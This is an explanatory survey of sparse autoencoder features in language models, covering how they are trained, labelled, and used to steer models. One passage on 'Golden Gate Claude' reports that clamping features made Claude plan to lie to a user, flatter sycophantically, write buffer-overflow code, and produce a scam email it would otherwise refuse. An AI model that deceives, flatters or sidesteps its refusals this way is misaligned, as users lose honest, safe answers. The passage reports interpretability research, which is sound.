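# Using sparse autoencoder features to steer language models, detect anomalous inputs and find circuits

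## What is a sparse autoencoder feature?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. That activity consists of long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning. The SAE rewrites each list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. These entries are called features, and many of them seem to match things a person can name, such as legal language or words beginning with W. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Two papers from autumn 2023 established it for language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied it to two small open models, and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied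 it to a model with a single layer. Researchers have since tried to use features to change what a model does, detect inputs it handles abnormally, and trace the steps behind its answers.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers (a vector) and uses these vectors to compute a probability for every token that could come next. To produce a passage, the software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

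The vector for each token passes through a stack of layers between input and output. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model that many SAE studies use, has 42 layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. The attention part moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) points out that the word "bar" therefore has the same internal representation in a sentence about closing times as in a sentence about metal, if the words before it match. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part treats each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the MLP's neurons.

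Both parts add their result to the token's vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the bottleneck through which earlier layers pass information to all later ones. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token. In Pythia-70M, one of the models Cunningham and colleagues studied, a residual-stream activation has 512 numbers.

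### Why single neurons are hard to read

An activation usually can't be understood by interpreting each of its numbers separately. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. There is even less reason to expect a single number in the residual stream to have a meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes this point for word vectors with a thought experiment. If you transform the vectors with an arbitrary invertible matrix and undo the transformation in the next set of weights, the model behaves exactly as before, although every coordinate now holds something different.

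According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction, meaning a fixed pattern of values across those dimensions. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are almost perpendicular. Directions that are not perpendicular interfere, so one active concept makes others look slightly active too. If each concept is rare, such interference is also rare, and a nonlinear function can filter out the weak false signals. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a tiny network that compressed five concepts into two numbers and then reconstructed them. The network represented only the two most important concepts when all five were always present, but as they became sparse, meaning rarely present, it also represented others in directions that were not perpendicular,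 with some interference.

A toy network shows that superposition can happen, but not that it explains large models. Bricken and colleagues also found that neurons can become polysemantic without superposition. For example, a model might have one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common inputs, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one input, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the neuron that fires for two inputs. In their review of the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) leave open whether superposition is fundamentally valid or merely a useful way to think. They add that the strongest form of the underlying assumption, that models represent every concept as a direction, is false for some models.

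### The equations

Suppose the hypothesis is roughly right. An activation x is then a sum of a few directions from a long unknown list, and the task is to recover the list from many examples of x. An SAE attempts this in two steps:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which turns the n numbers in x into the M numbers in z, where M is much larger than n. Each entry of z is the activation strength of one feature. The encoder compares x with a learned pattern for each feature and adds an offset, then the function σ sets weak results to zero. The second line is the decoder, which approximately reconstructs x from the nonzero activations. Each column of W_dec is the direction d_i of one feature, so the reconstruction x̂ is b_dec + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + ..., with most of the z_i equal to zero. Jørgensen and Hansen treat the encoder as a detector and the decoder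 as a generator, and they take the decoder direction to be the feature itself, because a pattern that detects a signal well can differ from the signal.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sparsity penalty on z)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards the use of few features. The constant λ sets the trade-off between them. Neither term measures whether a feature is meaningful, and nobody supplies a list of concepts to look for. Researchers hope that the sparse description that best balances the two terms will also be one that people can interpret.

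The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the number of features active on a token. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons and concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 features. Newer dictionaries are much larger. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) presents dictionaries of about 64,000 features for Qwen3-8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. These dictionaries have an L0 of 50 or 100, so fewer than one feature in 600 is active on any token.

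SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The L1 variant, which both 2023 papers used, penalises the sum of all activation strengths, but this also shrinks the strengths of features that should be active. TopK keeps the K largest entries of z for each token and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature, zeroes everything below it, and in its standard form penalises L0 directly. The choice affects reconstruction but seems to have little effect on readability. Lieberum and colleagues report that human raters found JumpReLU and TopK features about equally interpretable.

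No SAE rebuilds its input perfectly. The reconstruction error e = x − x̂ is the part of the activation that the dictionary misses, and it can be large. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features. The model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. Careful experimenters therefore change the entries of z that interest them and then add e back. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that the measured effect would otherwise include both the effect of the edit and the damage from poor reconstruction.

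### How a feature gets its label

Training produces numbered features without names, and there are too many for people to inspect, so most projects use a language model to describe them. Cunningham and colleagues used a procedure that researchers at OpenAI had designed for neurons. A language model is given passages on which the feature is active and describes what they share. A language model then uses that description to predict how strongly the feature will fire on other passages. The correlation between predicted and actual strengths is the feature's interpretability score.

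GPT-4's descriptions of the first five features in one dictionary varied in quality. Its description of one feature as instances of the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, while "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19. A vague description, "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, which is worse than having no description. On average, SAE features still scored higher than single coordinates, random directions or the output of older statistical methods, though this advantage had almost disappeared by the model's final layer.

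Lamsiyah and colleagues, who surveyed 138 studies, treat a feature's label as a hypothesis. They consider the label weak if it rests only on selected examples that activate the feature, and stronger if it also correctly predicts that the feature will stay inactive on similar text that the label doesn't describe. For example, a feature labeled "legal terms" should stay inactive on formal prose about other subjects.

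Even an accurate label of this kind describes when a feature fires, not what it causes. Cunningham and colleagues examined a feature that fires almost only on apostrophes. When they removed it from the residual stream, the main effect was to make the model less likely to predict the letter "s" as the next token. "Apostrophes" is a good label for the feature's input, but "an s comes next" would better describe its effect on the output.

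The two sides fit together in this example, but they don't have to. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) examines them separately, using only the weights. It compares each feature's encoder pattern with the model's input tokens, and its decoder direction with the output tokens it makes more likely. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, many features matched a coherent group of input tokens and almost none matched a coherent group of output tokens. In the late layers the pattern was reversed. In two Gemma 2 models, only about a quarter of features, averaged over layers, pointed to a coherent group of output tokens, though that share depends on the paper's choice of thresholds. Other features may act less directly, for instance by changing which earlier tokens the next attention layer draws on, and a label written from example texts would miss that.

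Liu and Deng then tested some of the predicted effects by ablation, which means removing a component to see what changes. Deleting a feature with a clear output group shifted the raw score of its main token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for a feature of similar size without such a group. Decoder weights therefore provide information about a feature's effects that the texts activating it do not.

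### Three proposed uses

Bricken and colleagues already listed the main applications in 2023, as things that a good dictionary would make possible.

Steering means changing a model's output by editing its activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Features looked suited to this because each one can be edited separately and seems to represent a single concept, and its label suggests in advance what the edit will do.

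Anomaly detection means finding inputs that the model processes unusually. If ordinary text activates a familiar set of features, a strange input might activate rare features or unusual combinations of features, and the features' labels might indicate what is strange about it.

Circuit identification means finding the subset of internal units and connections that accounts for a behaviour. Circuits made of polysemantic neurons are hard to interpret, and researchers hoped that circuits made of features would have fewer and more legible parts. In an early experiment that supported this, Cunningham and colleagues gave a model sentences in which it had to work out who receives a snack, then copied in activations from a version with a different recipient. They needed to change fewer SAE features than principal components (directions from a standard statistical method) to shift the model's predictions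 by the same amount. Much of the later work on circuits uses transcoders, a relative of the SAE that imitates how an MLP layer transforms its input.

Success at one of these does not imply success at the others. In Lamsiyah and colleagues' example, a feature may predict a text's sentiment, steer sentiment, or take part in the model's own computation of sentiment, and each claim needs its own test.

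### The simple rivals

Two older techniques, which need much less compute, are alternatives to features for steering and for detecting anomalous inputs. One of them, the linear probe, is a classifier that detects a property from activations. It computes w · x + c, a weighted sum of the activation's numbers plus a constant, and a researcher fits w and c on examples with known labels. An SAE's encoder does a very similar calculation for each feature, so Jørgensen and Hansen view an SAE as a large set of linear probes whose labels nobody knows yet.

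The counterpart for steering is the difference-in-means vector:

v = (average activation on texts with the property) − (average activation on texts without it)

A steering vector is any direction that a researcher adds to a model's residual stream to steer it, whether or not the direction comes from an SAE. One way to get a steering vector v is to subtract one set of activations from another, just as subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" gives a gender direction. The researcher then adds αv to the residual stream, where α sets the strength. Steering with an SAE feature usually works the same way, with the feature direction d in place of v.

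These methods are the fair comparison for SAEs because they use the same activations and often the same information. Someone who wants a feature for, say, toxic language usually finds it by comparing average feature activations on toxic and harmless texts, which is one of the two approaches that *Qwen-Scope* describes. The same texts would be enough to fit a probe or compute a difference in means, which takes almost no computing power. Lieberum and colleagues, by contrast, used more than a fifth of the computing power that went into training GPT-3 to train a full set of SAEs. The distinctive advantage of an SAE is that it doesn't need a concept chosen in advance, so it may find one that nobody thought to look for. A good probe shows only that information is present in the activations, and the model may not use that information.

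### The public dictionaries

Because SAEs are expensive to train, most researchers test ones that someone else has trained. The most widely used collection is Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in August 2024. It has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total. They cover every layer of the Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and a few layers of the model with 27 billion. *Llama Scope* (2024) followed in October with 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B.

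The interpretability company Goodfire released SAE dictionaries for two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each dictionary covers only one layer, layer 19 in the 8B model and layer 50 in the 70B model, so a negative result on the 70B model may reflect the choice of layer. Goodfire also offered a demonstration interface and an API for its SAEs, but a February 2026 update to *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* lists both as deprecated.

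Two newer collections are broader. Gemma Scope 2, dated December 2025 on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes transcoders throughout so that others can study circuits. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Google DeepMind team recommends residual-stream SAEs with an L0 of 30 to 60 for steering and transcoders for circuits, and mentions that it has given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. Qwen-Scope, from May 2026, covers every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with TopK SAEs. Most published comparisons still use the older Gemma 2 and Llama dictionaries.

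## How does steering with a feature work?

To steer with a feature, a researcher changes that feature's value in the SAE's representation of an activation, then passes the changed activation to the rest of the model. This amounts to adding a multiple of one vector to the activation. Choosing the size of the multiple and where to add it takes more work.

### The edit, step by step

Suppose someone has already chosen a feature f. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe a recipe that Jørgensen and Hansen later wrote out as equations. At the chosen layer, for each token:

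1. Encode the activation x to get the feature strengths z.
2. Decode z to get the reconstruction x̂, and keep the error e = x − x̂.
3. Replace z_f with a chosen value α and leave every other entry alone.
4. Decode the edited list and add e back.
5. Pass the result, x', to the next layer.

The decoder only adds up directions, so replacing z_f with α changes one term of the sum. The edited reconstruction is x̂ + (α − z_f) d_f, where d_f is the feature direction. Adding the error cancels x̂:

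x' = x̂ + (α − z_f) d_f + (x − x̂) = x + (α − z_f) d_f

The edit depends only on the feature's current strength and direction, not on the other features or how well the dictionary reconstructs the rest of the activation.

Take a residual stream with two dimensions, where x = (1, 2), d_f = (0.6, 0.8) and z_f = 2. Clamping the feature to α = 10 gives

x' = (1, 2) + 8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5.8, 8.4)

Decoding the edited features and adding back the error gives the same answer. If f is the only active feature and b_dec is zero, the reconstruction x̂ is (1.2, 1.6) and the error e is (−0.2, 0.4). Decoding with f at a strength of 10 gives (6, 8), and adding e gives (5.8, 8.4).

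The error term matters because without it, the next layer in this example would receive (1.2, 1.6) instead of (1, 2) even if the researcher changed no feature. In a real model, this would happen at every token. The dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so leaving out the error term could remove up to 35% of it before any steering began.

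### Clamping, adding, scaling and ablating

Researchers use "steering" for several edits that behave differently on tokens where the feature is already active.

| Edit | New activation | Result for x = (1, 2), z_f = 2 | Where the feature is inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp to α = 10 | x + (α − z_f) d_f | (5.8, 8.4) | adds 10 d_f |
| Add a constant α = 10 | x + α d_f | (7, 10) | adds 10 d_f |
| Scale by m = 3 | x + (m − 1) z_f d_f | (3.4, 5.2) | no change |
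| Ablate (set to zero) | x − z_f d_f | (−0.2, 0.4) | no change |

Clamping and adding have the same effect wherever the feature is inactive, which is nearly everywhere for a sparse feature. Adding is simpler because it doesn't need the encoder. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses this method with a fixed α of 5. Scaling can strengthen or weaken a concept that is already in the text but can't introduce a new one.

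A clamp can also set a feature to a negative strength, even though the encoder never outputs one. This pushes the activation away from the feature direction. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for AI assistants to −2 times its maximum and asked the model who it was, it answered that it was a person who was there to help.

### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known demonstration of clamping dates from May 2024. Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized commercial model at the time. Roughly 65% of the largest SAE's features never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did.

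One of these features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It fired on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the SAE's training data contained only text. When the researchers clamped the feature to 10 times the highest value they had observed in that data, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

Later that week the company opened a steered version to the public for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, when asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It also wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in his own *Golden Gate Claude* that he asked for names for a pet pelican, and the first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

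The paper also tried features related to safety:

| Feature | Clamp, as a multiple of its maximum | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Internal conflict | 2× | revealed a word that it had claimed to forget |
| Unsafe code | 5× | wrote C code with a buffer overflow and never freed the memory |
| Sycophantic praise | 5× | called a user who claimed to have coined "stop and smell the roses" an unmatched genius |
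| Secrecy | 5× | planned, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user |
| Scam emails | 10× | wrote a scam email that it would otherwise refuse to write |
| Hatred and slurs | 20× | alternated between racist text and attacks on itself for writing it |

These are individual examples, and the paper gives no success rates for them. Templeton and colleagues stress that they have not shown any feature to be useful for safety.

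They compared feature steering with ordinary steering vectors on seven concepts for which feature steering had already worked. For each concept, they built a difference vector from the one or two examples that had helped them find the feature. The vector worked about as well as the feature for two concepts and failed for the other five. The comparison favours features because it includes only concepts where feature steering had succeeded, and the difference vectors were built from almost no data.

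### Layer, tokens and strength

Each SAE belongs to one layer, so a user first has to choose a layer that has an SAE. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle of the model because they expected to find abstract concepts there. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, used layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, about four-fifths of the way through, arguing that concepts are easier to separate there. Jørgensen and Hansen developed their method on layer 32 of the 9B model and checked it on layer 17, which they picked arbitrarily. These are rules of thumb, and a good layer for one feature may be a poor one for another.

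The next choice is which tokens to edit. Templeton and colleagues edited every token in the prompt and the answer. Jørgensen and Hansen did too, including the marker that opens every text. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* edits only the tokens the model generates, which leaves the model's representation of the prompt unchanged. Editing the prompt also changes the information that later tokens receive from it through attention.

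Strength is the most delicate setting, and published values are hard to compare because the units differ. Templeton and colleagues measured strength in multiples of a feature's maximum activation and usually tried values between −10 and 10. Jørgensen and Hansen used raw activation strengths from 100 to 575 and chose one for each feature because they didn't expect a single value to suit every feature. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) clamps a group of features to one or two times their average activation on cases the model had correctly classified as hazards.

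Interesting effects usually required values outside the feature's natural range. Templeton and colleagues suspect this is because a concept normally activates several related features together, so a single feature has to make up for the absence of the others. If they are right, steering with several features at once should help. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) does this by adding the directions of the selected features and rescaling the sum to length 1. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that combining similar features improves steering.

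A larger group can also include features unrelated to the task. Xie looked for features that would make a model answer in JSON, a data format. Two of the most active ones concerned API requests and programming concepts, but they were just as prominent without the JSON instruction, and steering with them didn't help. Xie therefore discards features that are also among the most active on the prompt without that instruction, and steers with only one of the remaining features.

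### Why too much strength causes repetition

When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature to 100 times its maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. Transformer layers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before they use it, so its direction matters more than its size, and adding a large multiple of d_f turns every activation towards d_f. For example, (1, 2) and (2, −1) are perpendicular. If the feature has strength 2 on the first and 0 on the second, clamping it to 1,000 on both leaves them less than a fifth of a degree apart. The information that distinguished them is still there, but it is tiny compared with what the edit added. Much of the repetition occurs because later layers receive nearly the same input at every position, so the model tends to predict the same next token each time.

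How well steering works also depends on the type of feature. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that features tied to particular tokens overwrite the next-token prediction, so strong steering makes the model repeat those tokens. Its method instead trains features to stay active over a whole passage, and the paper finds that steering with these features works over a wider range of strengths.

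Some researchers set the steering strength, α, by checking the output for repetition. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) starts at α = 15 and lowers it by 1 at a time until the repetition stops. But a check for repeated words can miss repeated phrases, so a user who relies on it could easily settle on a strength that is still too high. In one setting in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), a repeated-word detector flagged none of the steered texts, although their vocabulary was only 0.35 times as varied as that of unsteered text. The steered texts were grammatical but kept reusing the same phrases.

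Xie's solution is to steer hard at the start of the answer and then let go:

α_t = α / (1 + ωt)^k

Here t counts the generated tokens from zero, and ω and k together set how quickly the strength falls. With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, the strength is 400 on the first token, about 119 on the second, 50 on the third and about 3 on the ninth. Xie also typically rescales each edited activation to its original length, which limits its size but not how much its direction changes.

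On maths word problems, steering Gemma 2 2B at a constant strength of 600 made it output "Since Since Since". A constant strength of 200 preserved some accuracy but worked less well than a decaying strength. With decay, steering with one feature raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, from 5.8% to 18.9%, counting an answer as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it. But starting the answer with the word "Since", without any steering, gave 18.4%. For the 9B model, the figures were 52.2% with a feature and 51.6% with the word "to". Decaying steering therefore seems to work here mainly by selecting an opening word. This isn't enough for an instruction that applies to the whole answer, such as writing in capitals, and Xie kept the strength constant for those tasks.

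### Using the dictionary to build a better vector

Clamping a feature steers the model along that feature's direction, which is not always the best direction for producing its concept. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) describe a feature in Gemma 2 2B that fires on the name of a month when it follows a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with this feature made the model write the digits of years, which tend to come next in a date.

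Their alternative, SAE-targeted steering, uses the SAE to measure what steering does:

1. Steer the model with each of 50,000 different vectors, taken from a larger dictionary for the same layer, and collect short texts.
2. Run these texts back through the model and record how much the average strength of each of 16,384 features differs from its average on unsteered text.
3. Fit a linear formula, ŷ = vM + b, that predicts these changes ŷ from the steering vector v.
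4. For a target feature j, compute s = M_j/‖M_j‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖ and rescale it to length 1.

M_j, the column of M for the target feature, points in the direction with the largest predicted effect on that feature. The vector b contains the changes that the formula predicts regardless of the steering vector, and subtracting the Mb term is meant to counteract those changes.

The formula doesn't explicitly penalise effects on other features, but Chalnev and colleagues think the training data does so indirectly. They set each vector's strength to raise the model's prediction loss by 0.5, so vectors that disturbed many features got a lower strength and showed smaller effects. An exact algebraic solution for the desired effect performed much worse, averaging 0.12 in their tests against 0.36 for the simple formula.

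Those scores come from nine topics, such as weddings, London and anger. GPT-4o-mini rated each text from 0 to 1 for how well it matched the topic and for how coherent it was, and the score is the product of the two ratings. With each method at its best strength, the average score on Gemma 2 2B was 0.36 for targeted steering, 0.22 for a difference-in-means vector and 0.13 for the plain feature direction. Text steered with the plain London direction never mentioned the city and scored 0.006, while the targeted vector scored 0.54. Targeted steering's advantage shrank on the 9B model, where the difference-in-means vector scored higher on four of the nine topics.

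Targeted steering still depends on someone picking the right feature, and there may not be one. The 9B dictionary had no feature that fired only on London, so the researchers combined three broader ones. In *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, Soo, Guang and colleagues (2025) choose the features automatically. They compute a difference in means from the feature strengths instead of the raw activations. They discard features with an activation density above 1% and those that fire most strongly on the marker at the start of a text. From the rest, they keep only the largest positive and negative differences, which they turn into a steering vector with the linear formula from Chalnev and colleagues.

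On the same nine topics, this method averaged 0.47 on the 2B model, compared with 0.37 for targeted steering, and was the best of four methods on eight topics. On the 9B model, it averaged 0.40, compared with 0.35, and was best on four topics. Soo and colleagues tuned the number of features to keep, a setting the other methods don't have, so part of the gain may come from tuning.

Encoding the texts before subtracting matters. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) warns that computing an ordinary difference-in-means vector first and then putting it through the SAE can give misleading results. An SAE learns to reconstruct whole activations, not differences between them. Its feature strengths also can't be negative, so it can't show that the desired texts contain less of something.

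The dictionary can also clean up a vector that comes from ordinary activations. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, look for the k features that best separate texts with a concept from texts without it. They favour features whose average strengths differ most between the two groups and vary least within them. They multiply the strengths of these features by a factor m, decode, add the error back, and compute a steering vector from the altered activations. For a difference in means v, this works out as

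v' = v + (m − 1) Σ (z̄_i⁺ − z̄_i⁻) d_i

where the sum runs over the k selected features and the bars denote averages over texts with (+) and without (−) the concept. So "denoising" removes nothing. It amplifies the selected part until the rest matters less. The SAE is needed only to build the vector, not while the model runs.

Zhao and colleagues tested six concepts on Llama-3.1-8B, steering with both difference-in-means vectors and directions from linear probes. They measured how much steering increased the share of outputs with the desired behaviour, and report improvements of 4 to 16 percentage points. For political speech, the difference in means raised the share from 20% to 36%, and for sycophancy, the probe direction raised it from 10% to 22%. For corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, the difference in means raised it from 28% to 30%, which is below the reported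 range.

All the changes on Llama were improvements, which supports the method. But each concept had only 50 test prompts, so a gain of 4 percentage points means two more successes. The researchers tried seven values of k and five of m, and picking the best of those 35 combinations could produce a gain that small by chance. The larger gains, of five to eight prompts, are harder to explain that way.

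## Which features can steer a model?

Many features that reliably detect a concept don't produce it when amplified. A feature's label describes what it fires on, so a label that matches the desired concept doesn't guarantee the feature will steer the model toward it.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) illustrates this with two features from Gemma 2. One, in layer 8, fires on the word "primary". Amplifying it while the model continued the sentence "She saw a" produced an ordinary sentence about a teacher at medium strength and "school school school" at high strength. The feature acted like an input, and the model carried on as if the previous word had been "primary". The other, in layer 22, promotes "hair" and its variants. At a well-chosen strength, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. It repeated "hair" endlessly only when the strength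 was too high.

### The output score

Arad and colleagues propose an output score that separates these two kinds of feature without generating any text. They compute it in three steps:

1. Multiply the feature direction, after the model's usual final rescaling, by the matrix that turns final activations into logits. Logits are the raw scores from which a model computes next-token probabilities. Keep the 20 tokens with the highest logits. Researchers call this shortcut the logit lens.
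2. Run the model on the neutral opening "In my experience," and raise the feature's strength by 10 times that of the most active feature.
3. Find which of the 20 tokens the model now ranks highest, and record its rank r and probability p.

The output score is the amount by which steering raises

P = (1 − r/V) p

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The rank hardly matters in practice. At most 99 tokens can be more likely than one with a probability of 0.01, and Gemma 2 has about 256,000 tokens. The score is therefore close to the probability that steering gives to the feature's best-placed token. It was 0.81 for the "hair" feature and 0.000005 for "primary".

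A corresponding input score measures how many of the tokens that most activate a feature are also on its list of 20 tokens. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of the 2B and 9B models. Like Liu and Deng, they found that features in early layers mostly match input tokens and features in late layers mostly promote output tokens. Few features scored high on both measures, and those that did tended to promote words that accompany the concept. For example, a feature whose top token was "contact" made the model write about "lenses".

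To test the output score, they steered with each feature after 50 sentence openings and counted how many tokens in each short continuation came from that feature's list. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 across all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing features at random made no difference to the average. The test is partly circular, because the output score and the count use the same list of tokens.

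AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent test. A language model gives each steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The score is their harmonic mean, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. Arad and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of concepts and features from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31.

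Arad and colleagues measure their two- to threefold improvement against AxBench's SAE results, 0.191 and 0.140, which were lower than their own results without filtering. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose feature failed the test. Someone who needs one of those concepts learns that the feature is unsuitable, but still has to find another.

Choosing features that detect a concept better does little to improve steering. AxBench also selected, for each concept, the feature that best separated labelled texts with the concept from texts without it. Steering scores barely changed, at 0.186 in layer 20 and 0.143 in layer 31.

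### Do more interpretable dictionaries steer better?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, asked the same question about whole dictionaries. They trained 90 SAEs, 30 each for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 3B. The SAEs covered five architectures and six levels of sparsity, with L0 from about 50 to 820.

The interpretability score came from a language model that described each feature from passages that activated it, then predicted which of 14 other passages would also activate it. The steering score was calculated as in AxBench. Both scores are averages over 100 features per SAE.

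Wang and colleagues compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the more interpretable SAE steers better in every pair of SAEs and 0 if it does so in half of the pairs. The correlation was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, for the sparsest SAEs, and there was no clear relationship at an L0 of 520 or more.

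They suspected that features with little effect on the output were distorting the comparison, so they designed a criterion to remove them. Δ Token Confidence measures how much amplifying a feature changes the model's certainty about the next token. In the version they settled on,

ΔC = log p_before − log p_after

where p_before and p_after are the probabilities of the most likely next token without and with steering. If amplification raises the top probability from 0.2 to 0.6, ΔC is about −1.1. A large change in either direction counts, and it doesn't matter which token gains. A feature could therefore do well by making the model certain of something irrelevant. Wang and colleagues guarded against this by dividing the ranked features into tiers, steering with them, and keeping the best tier for each SAE.

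| Model | No selection | Output score | Δ Token Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

The paper reports that Δ Token Confidence improves on the output score by an average of 52.52%. That number matches the average gap, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over steering without feature selection. On Gemma 2 2B, for example, the gains were 146% for Δ Token Confidence and 75% for the output score. Dividing the scores in the table gives smaller improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%. Δ Token Confidence won in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and architecture, but part of its lead may come from choosing a tier after seeing how well that tier steered.

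After this selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An SAE's interpretability score is therefore almost no use for predicting how well its best features steer. Interpretable features may still steer well. The interpretability scores came from the original random samples, so the comparison doesn't show whether the selected features were easy to interpret. The correlation may have fallen because less interpretable dictionaries contain more features with little effect, which lower the average until selection removes them. Whatever the reason, someone who plans to test features before using them has little reason to choose a dictionary by its interpretability score.

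### One label, several effects

A feature can also have different effects at different strengths. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* examines a feature in Qwen3-1.7B labeled "AI self-disclaimer", which fires on answers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions, but...". The unsteered model included a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Amplifying the feature would be expected to keep that rate high, but it reduced the rate to 34.4% at a strength of 500 and to zero at 1,000, and the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher.

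Only 12 of the 96 answers at a strength of 500 passed a check for repeated phrases and varied vocabulary, so this change could partly reflect damage to the text. A similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gives cleaner evidence. At a strength of −200, disclaimers fell from 97% to 61% of answers, and the share written as a collective "we" rose from 6% to 100%, while the vocabulary stayed almost as varied. A screen of the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no other coherent switch. This is weak evidence about how common such switches are, because strengths high enough to change Qwen's style usually also damaged its text.

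A feature's effect also depends on which other features change at the same time. The same paper reports tests on three Qwen features labelled as philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers, and wonder. Nothing in these labels suggests that the model needs the features to write a recipe. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and car-repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three at the same strength sometimes replaced the content with placeholders, as in a tomato soup recipe whose main ingredient was "Tomato Vc. 100+". This happened in 7 of 72 texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activations by about the same amount, and none of 360 for five other matched sets of three features.

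Editing the same feature at the same strength can have different effects on different texts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) deleted individual features after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They recorded how deleting each feature changed the logits of all possible next tokens in up to 64 texts where it was active. If a feature always promotes the same tokens, these changes should point in roughly the same direction across texts.

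The study covered two groups of features across three types of SAE. The "pointer-like" group contained 239 features that were active in nearly all examples of tasks whose answers depend on the prompt, such as copying a word from a random sequence or applying an invented rule. The "value-like" group contained features that help the model connect a city with its country.

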